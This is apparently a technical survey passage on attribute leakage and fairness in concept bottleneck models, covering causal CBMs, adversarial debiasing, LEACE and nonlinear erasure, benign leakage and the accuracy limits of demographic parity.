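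CBDebug doesn't stop attribute leakage in the text-based model, because the encoder stays frozen during retraining and the concept scores contain as much information about a person's gender as before. Retraining instead makes the label predictor less likely to use that information, since gender no longer helps to predict hair colour in the weighted data. This depends on having a marked concept that tracks the protected attribute. The CelebA model could be repaired partly because "male face" and "female face" were on its concept list. If developers had left them off in the hope of making the model fair, there might have been no concept to mark and no gender information for calculating the weights.

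The method also assumes that a concept is suspect either for the whole task or for none of it. This suits birds and backgrounds better than activities, since a football is legitimate evidence for kicking but may be a proxy for gender in another activity. The language model's instructions would also cause problems in a model of activities. They count surroundings and accompanying objects as suspect when these merely tend to occur with the label, so they might remove the stove from "frying".

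### Blocking a path between concepts

A developer may want to keep a suspect concept on the list but stop it from affecting the decision. Setting the concept to a fixed value stops its direct influence. It is harder to stop influence that passes through another concept, as when a manager's preference for attractive people affects whom the manager considers qualified.

*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* arranges the concepts in a graph of causes and effects to deal with such cases. In an ordinary CBM, every concept feeds directly into the label. In the causal version, each variable $V_i$ depends on its parents, the variables with an arrow pointing to it:

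$$V_i = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{parents}(i)} \theta_{ij}(x)\, V_j$$

Experts can supply the graph. Otherwise, an algorithm proposes arrows from correlations in the data, and a language model either sets the direction of the uncertain arrows or deletes them.

The hiring test uses CelebA photographs with two invented labels. A person is "qualified" if annotators marked them as attractive, or as wearing both heavy makeup and lipstick. A person "should be hired" if they are qualified and have a pointy nose, which the imaginary role requires. The experimenters measured how much the hiring prediction changes when "attractive" is switched from absent to present:

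$$\text{effect} = E[\hat Y \mid do(\text{attractive} = 1)] - E[\hat Y \mid do(\text{attractive} = 0)]$$

The notation $do(\cdot)$ means that someone sets the value inside the model, as in a concept intervention. The experimenters then fixed "qualified" at one value and measured the effect again. The first version of the paper gives these results, in percentage points:

| Model | Effect before | Effect after fixing "qualified" |
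|---|---|---|
| CBM, linear label predictor | 12.3 | 21.9 |
| CBM, nonlinear label predictor | 12.5 | 11.8 |
| Concept embedding model | 19.0 | 8.2 |
| Causally reliable CBM | 25.1 | 0.0 |

In the causal model, "attractive" can affect the hiring decision only through "qualified", so fixing "qualified" removes that effect. The other models connect "attractive" directly to the decision, and fixing "qualified" leaves that connection in place. In the linear CBM, the effect grew, probably because fixing "qualified" moved many predictions closer to the threshold, where a given change in one score makes more difference.

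The 0.0 follows from the design, because once "qualified" is held constant, the graph has no other path from "attractive" to the decision. The test therefore confirms that the model works as built. Before the intervention, the causal model had the largest effect of the four. Holding "qualified" constant is harmless here only because the label was defined entirely by looks. In actual hiring, it would also erase every real difference in qualifications.

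"Attractive" stands in for a protected attribute in this test. The concept list also included "male", but the experimenters did not report its effect on hiring, even though a rule based on makeup and lipstick would presumably qualify far more women than men.

More importantly for leakage, the test changes a named concept but not the photograph. The weights $\theta_{ij}(x)$ come from a network that receives information from the photograph, including the face. Suppose two applicants both have "qualified" and "pointy nose" set to 1, and the network assigns them weights of 1 and 1 for one face but 0.5 and 0.5 for the other. Their hiring scores would be 2 and 1, although every concept is the same. The measured effect of "attractive" would still be 0.0, because switching that concept doesn't change the photograph or the weights. The paper proves that the model can approximate any function of its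 input, whatever the graph looks like. The paper presents this as an advantage for accuracy, but it also means that the graph alone cannot keep a person's sex out of the decision.

Another experiment in the same paper shows how an unwanted feature can still affect the answer after its arrow is removed. The task was to classify digits as odd or even, and in the training images a digit's colour was correlated with the answer. The language model correctly deleted the arrow from colour to parity. On test images with random colours, the causal model was right only 50% of the time, the same as the other models, and it reached 100% only when the experimenters supplied the true digit. The encoder had evidently learned to use colour to predict the digit, so colour still affected the answer through the digit concept.

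## Can the protected attribute be trained out or erased?

Developers who know the sex or race of the people in their training photographs can target that attribute directly, even if no named concept indicates it. They can train the model so that a second classifier fails to guess the attribute, or they can find the part of the concept scores that differs between groups and remove it. Tong and colleagues tried the first approach on their activity classifier, and it reduced gender bias about three times as much as zeroing suspect concepts. Nobody appears to have tested the second approach on a CBM, so the evidence for it comes from other networks.

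### Training against an adversary

The second classifier is called an adversary. It receives something that the model computes and learns to predict the protected attribute $A$ by minimizing its own loss, $L_A$. The label predictor meanwhile minimizes

$$L_Y - \lambda L_A,$$

so it gains whenever the adversary does badly. Here $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy on the task the developers will trade for a worse adversary.

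Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, gave the adversary the model's output. With cross-entropy as its loss, the best possible adversary still has a loss equal to the uncertainty about $A$ that remains once the output is known, which is $H(A) - I(\hat Y; A)$. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$L_Y + \lambda\, I(\hat Y; A) - \lambda H(A).$$

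The last term is constant, so the label predictor's loss in effect rises by $\lambda$ for every bit that its output reveals about the attribute. The penalty of Galliamov and colleagues applied to all information about the image, including the stove, whereas this one applies to information about a stove only if stoves are more common with one sex.

The result holds only if the adversary is optimal and training converges. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that convergence is hard to guarantee, in theory and in practice. On census records, their model predicted income with error rates that differed by no more than about one percentage point between the two protected groups. But a weak adversary is easy to defeat. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) point out in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that a new classifier trained afterwards may still recover an attribute that the adversary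 could not.

### What the adversary receives

The same derivation works for other inputs to the adversary, and each one penalizes different information.

| The adversary receives | Penalized information | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | $I(\hat Y; A)$ | Information in the scores that the prediction does not reveal |
| Prediction and true label | $I(\hat Y; A \mid Y)$ | The same, and differences that the true label explains |
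| Concept scores | $I(\hat C; A)$ | Nothing, but accurate proxies are lost too |
| Concept scores and concept labels | $I(\hat C; A \mid C)$ | Proxy concepts and group-dependent labels |

The first two rows correspond to demographic parity and equalized odds, and Zhang and colleagues describe both. The last row penalizes attribute leakage itself, but no published work appears to test it. The last two rows require a trainable encoder, because the label predictor cannot change the scores it receives.

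An adversary that receives only the prediction can lead a model to use the protected attribute. In an artificial test by Zhang and colleagues, the inputs were the attribute $a$, which was 0 or 1, and a measurement $u$ that averaged one unit higher when $a$ was 1. Ordinary training gave each example a score of roughly $0.7u + 0.7a$. With the adversary, the score became $0.6u - 0.6a + 0.6$. The second model subtracts $a$ to cancel the difference in $u$ between the groups. Since $u - a$ has the same distribution in both groups, the prediction no longer reveals $a$.

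A CBM with leaky scores could do the same. Its label predictor could infer the cook's sex from the earlier "stove" and "oven" scores and use it to offset what the "a necktie" score reveals about it. The predictions would satisfy demographic parity even though the model used the cook's sex to make them.

### An adversary inside an ordinary network

Wang and colleagues, whose method Tong and colleagues adapted, placed the adversary inside the network. They first trained an ordinary network on ImSitu, then trained it further against an adversary at one of three places. For comparison, they blacked out parts of the photographs.

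| Change | F1 | Bias amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 20.5 |
| Faces blacked out | 37.3 | 19.8 |
| People blacked out | 22.8 | 10.1 |
| Adversary on the image | 36.9 | 15.5 |
| Adversary on intermediate features | 38.4 | 16.2 |
| Adversary on the final convolutional features | 37.9 | 6.6 |

Hiding faces made almost no difference. Hiding the whole person removed half the bias amplification but also lowered F1 by nearly half. The adversary on the final features removed two thirds of the bias amplification and lowered F1 by only 2.3 points. The adversary's position may not be the only reason for this result, since the three adversaries also had different architectures. These figures measure how much the network's outputs reveal about gender, so they do not show whether a new probe could still predict gender from the features.

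In a CBM, the nearest equivalent would be an adversary that tries to predict the protected attribute from the concept scores. That experiment is missing, although it would reveal the most about attribute leakage.

### Results for the ImSitu CBM

Tong and colleagues gave the adversary the model's output and retrained only the final layer. CLIP's concept scores did not change, so they contain as much information about gender after debiasing as before. Anyone who trains a new label predictor on these scores without the adversary could bring the bias back.

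| Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Bias amplification before | Bias amplification after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct classifier on CLIP features | 44.10% | 42.83% | 8.68 | 7.21 |
| CBM with sparsity | 41.51% | 40.06% | 8.19 | 6.87 |
| CBM with top-$k$ filter | 43.35% | 42.69% | 7.84 | 6.29 |

All three models lost between 1.3 and 1.6 points of bias amplification. The CBM with the top-$k$ filter lost the least accuracy.

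The paper's headline 28% reduction in bias compares the debiased top-$k$ CBM (6.29 points) with the direct classifier before debiasing (8.68 points), so it combines the effects of the bottleneck, the filter and the adversary. Compared with the same CBM before debiasing, the reduction is about 20%. The adversary reduced bias by 17% in the direct classifier, which has no concepts. When both models are debiased, the CBM's bias is 0.92 points lower than the direct classifier's, a difference of about 13%.

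The remaining amplification of 6.29 points may be less serious than it looks. By the same rough calculation as before, someone could guess gender correctly from the debiased top-$k$ model's predictions about 61.2% of the time, down from 62.8%, compared with 61.5% from the true activities. Mistakes that are the same for men and women could therefore account for all of the remaining amplification, though the calculation can't show that they do.

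The adversary may also have lowered the measure without making the model treat men and women more equally. Tong and colleagues think it works partly by "decreasing the confusion matrix's gender correlation", that is, by changing which activities the model confuses. In the earlier example with four verbs, the model confused lifting with pushing and frying with stirring, and gender could be guessed from its predictions 60% of the time. If it instead confused lifting with frying and pushing with stirring, it would be confusing activities more common among men with ones more common among women, and the figure would fall to 50%. Each model makes the same mistakes for men as for women, but training against the adversary favours the second model, even though its mistakes are less plausible.

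### How the contributions to "frying" changed

One argument for debiasing a CBM rather than an ordinary network is that people can inspect what changed. Tong and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which photographs of people painting mostly show men painting walls and women painting pictures. Debiasing should then lower the weights of the concepts "ladder", "roof" and "artist" and raise those of "brush" and "paint".

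For "frying", Tong and colleagues compared each concept's average contribution before and after. The largest increases went to concepts clearly associated with frying. Some of the large decreases were in concepts that also fit other activities, such as "a kitchen timer", which could equally suggest cooking. These changes are roughly what one would hope for, but some of the large changes in weight involved concepts unrelated to frying, which they take as further evidence of leakage.

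These changes are hard to interpret individually. Each average covers only the photographs that the model classified as frying, and debiasing changes which photographs those are, so a concept's average can move even if its weight does not. The weight on an unrelated concept may also have grown because its score correlates with gender and helps cancel a difference elsewhere, as in the artificial test of Zhang and colleagues. To tell these cases apart, an auditor would have to measure how each score differs between men and women doing the same activity.

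### Removing a direction from the scores

Erasure changes the scores themselves and needs no adversary. In the earlier two-score example, a woman's "stove" score is 0.2 lower than a man's and her "oven" score is 0.2 higher. On a graph with one score on each axis, the difference between the groups points along $(-1, 1)$. Projection removes any variation in that direction and keeps the rest, which here means replacing both scores with their average:

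$$\frac{s_1 + s_2}{2} = \frac{(0.3 + 0.6c - 0.2a) + (0.1 + 0.6c + 0.2a)}{2} = 0.2 + 0.6c.$$

The term for sex, $a$, is gone, and the term for the appliances, $c$, is unchanged. For both men and women, both scores are now 0.8 when the appliances are present and 0.2 when they are absent.

LEACE, a standard method from 2023, does this for any number of scores. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, give its formula for a vector $E$ with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

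$$E' = E - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{+1/2} (E - \mu)$$

From right to left, the formula centres the vector, rescales it so that its components are uncorrelated and have equal variance, picks out the direction in which the two groups' averages differ ($P$), and subtracts that part on the original scale. The $+$ marks an inverse that also works when some components are redundant. For an attribute with two values, LEACE removes at most one direction and changes the vectors as little as possible. Afterwards the groups have equal averages, and on the data used to fit the eraser, no linear predictor of the attribute can have a lower expected loss than a constant guess.

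### What happens to the named concepts

The average worked well in the example because stoves and ovens always appeared together. If they can appear separately, with true values $c_1$ and $c_2$, both scores become $0.2 + 0.3c_1 + 0.3c_2$. A photograph with only a stove then gets 0.5 for each score, and so does a photograph with only an oven. Because the "oven" score now also responds to stoves, a user who corrects it no longer knows which concept they are correcting.

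There is a way around this when the label predictor is linear. Applying a linear predictor to projected scores gives the same result as applying one with different weights to the original scores, and those weights satisfy

$$\sum_j w_j\, \delta_j = 0,$$

where $\delta_j$ is the difference between the average scores of women and men for concept $j$. In the two-score example this is the condition found earlier, that "stove" and "oven" must have equal weights. Developers could impose it during training and leave the scores and their names alone, although the leaked information would then stay in the scores.

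Projection also removes legitimate differences. If "a football" is the only concept whose average score differs between men and women, the direction removed is the football score itself, so projection replaces that score with a constant and the model loses good evidence of kicking. Erasure cannot restore information missing from the labels either. In a model like the one Li and colleagues trained on SkinCon, it could equalize the average erythema scores for light and dark skin, but it would not identify the patients whose redness the dermatologists had missed.

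### When the label and the attribute are correlated

Equalizing the averages can create a new difference between women and men doing the same thing. In the earlier example, the label is "frying" for 70% of the photographs of women and 40% of those of men. Suppose a fair score is $d$ higher for frying than for other activities, for men and women alike. Women's scores then average $0.3d$ higher than men's because more of the women are frying. An eraser that equalizes the averages has to remove this difference too. If frying still raises the score by $d$ in both groups, a woman's score must end up $0.3d$ lower than that of a man doing the same thing.

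He and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. When the label and the attribute are correlated, an eraser that equalizes the groups' average scores both overall and among people with the same label must also remove all linear signal about the label. This is the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds, applied to scores instead of predictions. They tested LEACE with 85 pairs of CelebA attributes on vectors from four image networks, including a version of CLIP. Among photographs with the same label, other classifiers could still detect the erased attribute in every network's vectors.

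TC-LEACE, an alternative to LEACE, removes only the attribute-related differences between people with the same label. On chest X-rays, where the label was a collapsed lung and the attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, it recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE. The equivalent for a CBM would be to compare people with the same concept labels, which would remove attribute leakage and keep the concept "a football" intact.

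### Nonlinear erasure

A linear guarantee does not ensure equal treatment in a CBM, even though the label predictor is often linear, because groups with equal average scores can still receive different decisions. The averages were equal in the earlier example, where the encoder shifted two scores together for men and in opposite directions for women. LEACE would change nothing there, and a linear label predictor could still treat the groups differently. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) constructs a similar case, with four points in a plane, where a curved boundary still separates the groups after LEACE.

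Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, used LEACE to erase sex, race and age together from the vectors that two medical image networks produced for real X-rays. For RAD-DINO, the AUC of a linear probe for sex fell from 0.998 to 0.683, but that of a small neural network fell only to 0.994. For BiomedCLIP, the neural network's AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.794. With BiomedCLIP, the classifier had called sick patients healthy more often among people under 40 than in the largest age group, and erasure reduced this gap from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points. Erasure can therefore make decisions fairer even when a strong probe can still recover the attribute.

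Several recent methods aim to defeat nonlinear probes as well:

- Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, train a projection to make the groups' whole distributions match, not just their averages. Removing more directions erases more of the attribute and more of everything else.
- *KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) converts each vector into a long list of nonlinear features and removes the directions in which the groups' averages differ there.
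- Simai and colleagues train an encoder whose output $Z$ is independent of the attribute, and a decoder that must rebuild the original vector from $Z$ and the attribute. The encoder therefore has a reason to keep everything else.

On vectors computed from short biographies, classifiers could predict gender from $Z$ with about 56% accuracy, roughly chance, and profession with 74% accuracy. When an earlier nonlinear method erased gender to the same level, classifiers predicted profession with 56% to 61% accuracy.

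*MANCE* (2026) reports that after LEACE, the 40 attributes in the CelebA image dataset could still be predicted about 6 percentage points better than chance on average, and only 16 fell to chance. Stronger methods also carry risks. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) reports that all its quadratic erasers, which go one step beyond linear ones, could backfire, and recommends using them with caution.

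None of these methods appears to have been tested on a concept bottleneck. Applying *KINDER* or the encoder of Simai and colleagues to the concept scores would replace them with unnamed numbers, so predictions could no longer be explained by named concepts. It would be better to remove the attribute from CLIP's image vector before computing the scores. The decoder of Simai and colleagues could do this by rebuilding every vector with the same value of the attribute, say "female", so that the result depends only on $Z$. It is not known whether "a stove" would still match images of stoves afterwards. The theory also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the attribute, which is false for neckties and footballs when the attribute is gender.

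### Missing and mistaken attribute labels

All of these remedies need records of the protected attribute for training, and such records are often missing or unreliable. Once trained, most can be applied to new photographs without those records.

Random labeling mistakes do limited harm to linear erasure. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random and the groups are equally large, the difference between the groups' average scores shrinks by a fifth but keeps its direction, so LEACE still finds the right direction given enough data. Systematic mistakes are worse. If ImSitu's annotators tended to write "man" when they saw short hair or a necktie, for instance, an eraser would remove those cues most thoroughly and might leave other cues that reveal the gender of people who don't fit the pattern.

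Labels can also measure something other than their name suggests. Simai and colleagues used tweet datasets in which the "race" label is inferred from dialect. Askari and Golnari used X-ray records that merge Hispanic ethnicity into a few broad racial groups, and they excluded patients recorded as "Unknown" or "Other" when measuring how well the vectors encode race.

The number of labels matters too. He and colleagues show that the squared difference remaining on new data grows with the ratio of dimensions to labelled examples. By that rule, a CBM with 1,000 concepts would need about 25 times as many labelled photographs as one with 40 to get the same result.

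### Attributes nobody targeted

Training against gender does not directly target race or age. Tong and colleagues hope that visible concept weights will help people notice if bias grows for another attribute, but they could not check whether race or age bias grew because ImSitu has no labels for either.

Correcting a model for one protected attribute may also change how it treats another. In *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates*, Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2025) used an adversary to reduce racial bias in a model that predicts reoffending. The correction relied on two learned concepts, which were unnamed combinations of the input columns, so this was not a CBM in the usual sense. The ratio between the two racial groups' rates of positive predictions rose from 0.60 to 0.78, where 1 is parity, and accuracy fell from 66% to 62%. One of the two concepts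 responded mainly to older people, so the correction for race depended partly on age and could have changed how the model treats older people.

Mogharabin and colleagues measured gender and age gaps on CelebA. INLP, an older linear method, reduced the gender gap from 6.6 to 3.4 but raised the age gap from 2.7 to 8.5 and lowered accuracy from 91.1% to 85.7%. *KINDER* itself kept the age gap at 2.3 and accuracy at 92.2%, but reduced the gender gap only slightly, to 6.3.

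Erasure can create a new gap between groups even for the attribute it targets. In Askari and Golnari's BiomedCLIP experiment, erasure helped patients under 40, but it disadvantaged patients aged 80 and over. Before erasure, the classifier missed disease 2.7 percentage points less often in these older patients than in the largest age group. After erasure, it missed disease 3.5 points more often in them than in that group.

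## Should all leakage be removed?

The remedies so far treat leakage as a fault. Espinosa Zarlenga disputes this in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026. He argues that a model with an incomplete concept set needs some leakage to be accurate. His argument and experiments concern task leakage, so any implications for leakage of sex or race are inferences.

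### The case against leakage

Critics of leakage argue that it makes interventions unreliable and explanations misleading, and that it helps models learn shortcuts.

Correcting a concept score deletes any extra information in it that the label predictor relies on. This probably explains the 67-point shortfall that Parisini and colleagues found in one model after giving it perfect concept values. Leakage can also make interventions less effective on images unlike those in the training data. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) had studied this problem earlier.

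*When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) gives an example of a misleading explanation from a model that recognizes pain in sheep from their faces. In a small set of test images, the model described six noses as an "extended V", a shape associated with pain, although annotators had marked all six as a "shallow U". The model predicted "no pain" for all six animals, and the "extended V" score counted in favour of that prediction. The score apparently tracked some other visual cue that is common in pain-free sheep. The predictions may well have been correct, but the explanations would have misled a farmer about the shape of the noses.

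A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is a poor basis for decisions elsewhere. The cook's sex is a shortcut in the earlier examples where "frying" is a more common label for women than for men.

### Why an accurate model may need leakage

When the concept list omits "scales", a model can recognize reptiles reliably only if information about scales reaches the label predictor some other way. Espinosa Zarlenga removed concepts from the bird dataset and found that accuracy fell most for models that limit task leakage, such as independently trained CBMs.

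He also argues that a model without leakage has little advantage in explaining its predictions. When concepts are missing, either kind of model gives only a partial explanation, so he sees no reason to prefer the less accurate one. But he overlooks a difference that matters for fairness. In a CBM without leakage, the true concept values fully determine the prediction, even when it is wrong. Unlike with a leaky model, someone who reads those values can therefore rule out any influence of the cook's sex except through the listed concepts.

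### Two conditions for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. He divides the representation of each concept into $\bar C_i$, the part that an intervention changes, and $R_i$, the rest. In a hybrid CBM, which uses unnamed numbers alongside the concept scores, $\bar C_i$ is the named score and the unnamed numbers are $R$.

**Sufficiency** requires the leaked part to contain everything that the image adds about the label once the concepts are known:

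$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C).$$

**Localization** requires each concept's own contribution to stay in the part that an intervention changes:

$$I(Y; \bar C_i \mid R_i, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i}),$$

where $-i$ means all the other concepts. If the unnamed numbers held a second copy of "stove", the named score would add almost nothing to them, and the left side would be near zero. Correcting "stove" might then change little, because the label predictor could rely on the copy.

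To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the usual training objective. It is the task loss after every concept has its true value:

$$L_{\text{int}} = E\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\big].$$

At each training step, the model computes its scores and unnamed numbers, replaces the scores with the true concept labels, and predicts the label from the result. The lowest loss it can reach is the uncertainty that remains about the label:

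$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; R \mid C).$$

The data fix $H(Y \mid C)$, so the loss falls only as $R$ becomes more informative about the label. This assumes that interventions leave $R$ intact. In an ordinary CBM with one number per concept, an intervention replaces that number, including any leaked information it carries. When models of this type classified animal photographs using only 9 of 85 concepts, jointly trained ones were more accurate than independently trained ones at first, but lost accuracy as the experimenter corrected their concept predictions.

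No term in the objective enforces localization. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that it emerges because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using a concept value that the intervention supplies is simpler than encoding the same information elsewhere. As evidence, he trained a network with $L_{\text{int}}$ but no concept loss, overwriting 22 of its neurons with concept labels during training. Those neurons came to predict their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%.

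### The test with 22 bird concepts

For the main experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga kept 22 of the 112 bird concepts. He compared an independently trained CBM with a hybrid CBM that had 500 unnamed numbers and used the new loss.

| | Hybrid CBM | Independent CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Average concept AUC | 93.65% | 93.90% |

The hybrid identified far more birds than the independent CBM, predicted the concepts about as well, and became more accurate when Espinosa Zarlenga corrected them. He also compared the five largest weights for each species. The hybrid and the independent CBM shared an average of 4.31 of the five, close to the 4.45 shared by two independent CBMs with different random starting points. A hybrid trained without the new loss shared only 2.01. He concludes that if the independent CBM counts as interpretable, the well-trained hybrid should too.

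The comparison of weights shows only that the named concepts kept the largest individual weights, not how much the 500 unnamed numbers contribute together. The unnamed numbers probably account for most of the 26-point gain in accuracy, since the two models predicted the concepts equally well. Adding up the named and unnamed contributions separately would show how much of each prediction comes from the concepts.

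The concept AUCs are also hard to interpret. In this version of the dataset, all photographs of a species have the same concept labels, even when a bird's tail or legs are out of view, so an encoder can predict the labels by recognizing the species instead of detecting each concept. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* reports that these labels match annotators' judgements of the individual photographs only about 82% of the time.

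According to the audit, some leakage can be necessary, but it can't be called benign unless we know where the extra information comes from. Much of it came from outside the relevant part of the image. When the experimenters restricted the encoder's features to small patches of the image, a probe's accuracy at identifying species from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, scores for body, wing and tail concepts often depended on the bird's head.

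### Corrections that make predictions worse

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, an October 2026 paper co-authored by Espinosa Zarlenga, weakens the original claim. It proves that correcting a concept can make a model's predictions much worse even when the model meets the localization condition exactly and comes arbitrarily close to sufficiency.

The proof uses a construction like this one. The true answer is $Y = C + 10U$, where $C$ is a named concept, $U$ is a factor missing from the list, and each is 0 or 1. The unnamed number encodes whether $U$ differs from the predicted concept, so the label predictor needs both that number and the predicted concept to compute $U$. When the predicted concept is wrong, the final prediction is off by 1. If a user corrects the concept but the unnamed number stays the same, the label predictor gets $U$ wrong, and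 the final prediction is off by 10.

The paper also reports tests of hybrid CBMs on 80 lists of 50 bird concepts. With $L_{\text{int}}$, correcting every concept slightly reduced the average task loss. But users rarely correct every concept, and 91.2% of the sampled sequences of corrections raised the loss above its starting value at some point. Adding a penalty for such increases lowered this share to 51.4% and made the remaining increases much smaller, with almost no effect on accuracy.

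*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the same loss but describes an unconstrained side channel as an "inscrutable, leak-prone prediction pathway". The paper's model learns how the unnamed numbers vary with the concepts, so correcting a concept also updates those numbers. This would not remove a protected attribute unrelated to the corrected concept. If stoves are equally common in photographs of men and women, correcting "stove" should not change what the model has stored about the cook's sex.

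### Benign leakage can be unfair

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts can violate fairness and privacy, which he considers a general problem of deep networks, and he does not claim that benign leakage is fair. In his conference slides, *Position* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), he questions only the claims that leakage harms interventions and interpretability. No published reply appears to test the definition on a protected attribute.

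The definition itself allows an inference. Suppose a photograph reveals the attribute $A$, and $A$ helps to predict the label once the concepts are known. If sufficiency holds exactly, the image adds nothing about the label for someone who knows $C$ and $R$, so $A$ adds nothing either, and $I(Y; A \mid C, R) = 0$. The chain rule then gives

$$I(Y; A \mid C) \le I(Y, R; A \mid C) = I(R; A \mid C) + I(Y; A \mid C, R) = I(R; A \mid C).$$

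For given concept values, the leaked part must therefore reveal at least as much about the attribute as the true label does.

For example, suppose half the photographs of each sex show a stove, and nobody is frying in the photographs without one. When there is a stove, the label is "frying" for 70% of the women and 40% of the men, and nothing else in the picture helps to predict it. A hybrid CBM has an accurate "stove" score and one unnamed number, which is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. This leakage is benign by Espinosa Zarlenga's definition, because sufficiency holds exactly and localization holds approximately, with the two sides of its formula at 0.36 and 0.35 bits.

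The most accurate label predictor then predicts "frying" for every woman at a stove and for no man. It recognizes all the women who are frying and none of the men, so it fails equalized odds as badly as possible. Correcting concepts would not expose the problem, because the "stove" score is already right. The unnamed number raises accuracy from 77.5% to 82.5%, and $L_{\text{int}}$ rewards the model for learning it.

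Sufficiency doesn't always have this effect. If the photographs clearly showed whether each person was frying, the leaked part could encode the true label. That part would still be correlated with sex, because the label is, but the model could be perfectly accurate and satisfy equalized odds.

He and colleagues, who study image vectors rather than CBMs, make a similar distinction between what a task label reveals about an attribute and what a vector reveals beyond that. The highest AUC that someone can reach by guessing the attribute from the label alone is

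$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\big|\Pr(Y=1 \mid A=1) - \Pr(Y=1 \mid A=0)\big|.$$

For the photographs with a stove, this is 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65. If a probe predicts sex from the unnamed numbers with an AUC above 0.65, the numbers contain more information about sex than the label does. A lower AUC doesn't rule this out.

To include fairness, a definition of benign leakage could therefore add a third condition, $I(R; A \mid C, Y) \approx 0$, which means that the leaked part reveals almost nothing about the attribute beyond what the concepts and the true label already do. This condition conflicts with sufficiency in the stove example, so developers would have to choose between the extra five points of accuracy and equal treatment.

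### The accuracy limit under demographic parity

Demographic parity is stricter in one respect, because it does not allow predictions to differ between groups even when the true labels do. Zhao and Gordon proved that this has an unavoidable cost. If a yes-or-no classifier satisfies demographic parity, its error rates in the two groups must satisfy

$$\text{Err}_0 + \text{Err}_1 \ge \big|\Pr(Y=1 \mid A=0) - \Pr(Y=1 \mid A=1)\big|.$$

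Suppose 60% of the women and 40% of the men in a set of photographs are frying. The classifier must predict "frying" equally often for both groups. If it does so for 50% of each, it must miss at least 10% of the women, who are frying, and wrongly include at least 10% of the men, who are not. Other rates only move the errors between the groups:

| Predicted "frying" in each group | Lowest error, women | Lowest error, men | Sum |
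|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 60% | 0% | 20% | 20% |

At least one group must have an error rate of 10% or more, but the overall error rate can be much lower. If only a tenth of the photographs show men and the classifier predicts "frying" for 60% of each group, the overall error rate can be as low as 2%, with all the errors on photographs of men.

The limit applies to every model, with or without a bottleneck, so better concepts cannot remove it. Relaxing the requirement lowers the limit. If the prediction rates may differ by 5 percentage points, the errors must add up to at least 15% instead of 20%. Equalized odds has no such limit, since a perfect classifier satisfies it.

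In practice, the loss of accuracy can be small. Zhao and Gordon trained ordinary networks to predict from census records whether a person earned at least $50,000, which was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women. With a moderately strong adversary, the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to earn that much fell from 18.9 to 3.2 percentage points, while the overall error rose only from 15.7% to 16.6%. With the strongest adversary, the gap was 2.8 points and the error 20.1%. The original network's error rates for men and women already added up to 27.5%, and the theoretical minimum for that sum under exact parity is 19.7%. This may explain why most of the gap could be removed with so little added error.

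The theorem also defines an error as a prediction that differs from the recorded label. If annotators apply a label more readily to women than to men, some of the errors that demographic parity requires may correct biased labels.

### When a decision should use the attribute

Using a protected attribute can be justified when the same evidence means different things in different groups. Under the World Health Organization's thresholds, for example, a haemoglobin level of 12.5 grams per decilitre counts as anaemia in a man but not in a woman who isn't pregnant. A model that had the blood result but no information about sex would have to misclassify either the man or the woman. Zhao and Gordon similarly show that hiding group membership helps to equalize error rates if the best decision rule is similar for both groups, but that this guarantee weakens as the rules diverge.

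The use of race is more controversial. Many American laboratories used to adjust estimates of kidney function according to whether a patient was Black. In 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended an equation that does not use race.

Fairness researchers also disagree about whether a model should receive the protected attribute. Tong and colleagues aim to keep it out of the decision, while Hardt and colleagues use it to adjust a trained model's predictions to achieve equalized odds.

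If a decision should depend on sex, developers can put "sex" on the concept list instead of letting it leak. Users can then see its weight and correct its value. Listing it also removes the pressure described above, because once $A$ is one of the concepts, $I(Y; A \mid C)$ is zero and sufficiency no longer requires the leaked part to encode $A$.

Including sex as a named concept can help even when the decision should not depend on it. Developers could train the model with this concept and then, when using it, average the probabilities it predicts with sex set to each value. Men and women with the same scores on the other concepts would then get the same prediction. This requires records of sex for the training data, and the other scores could still leak it, although the label predictor would gain less from using that leakage.
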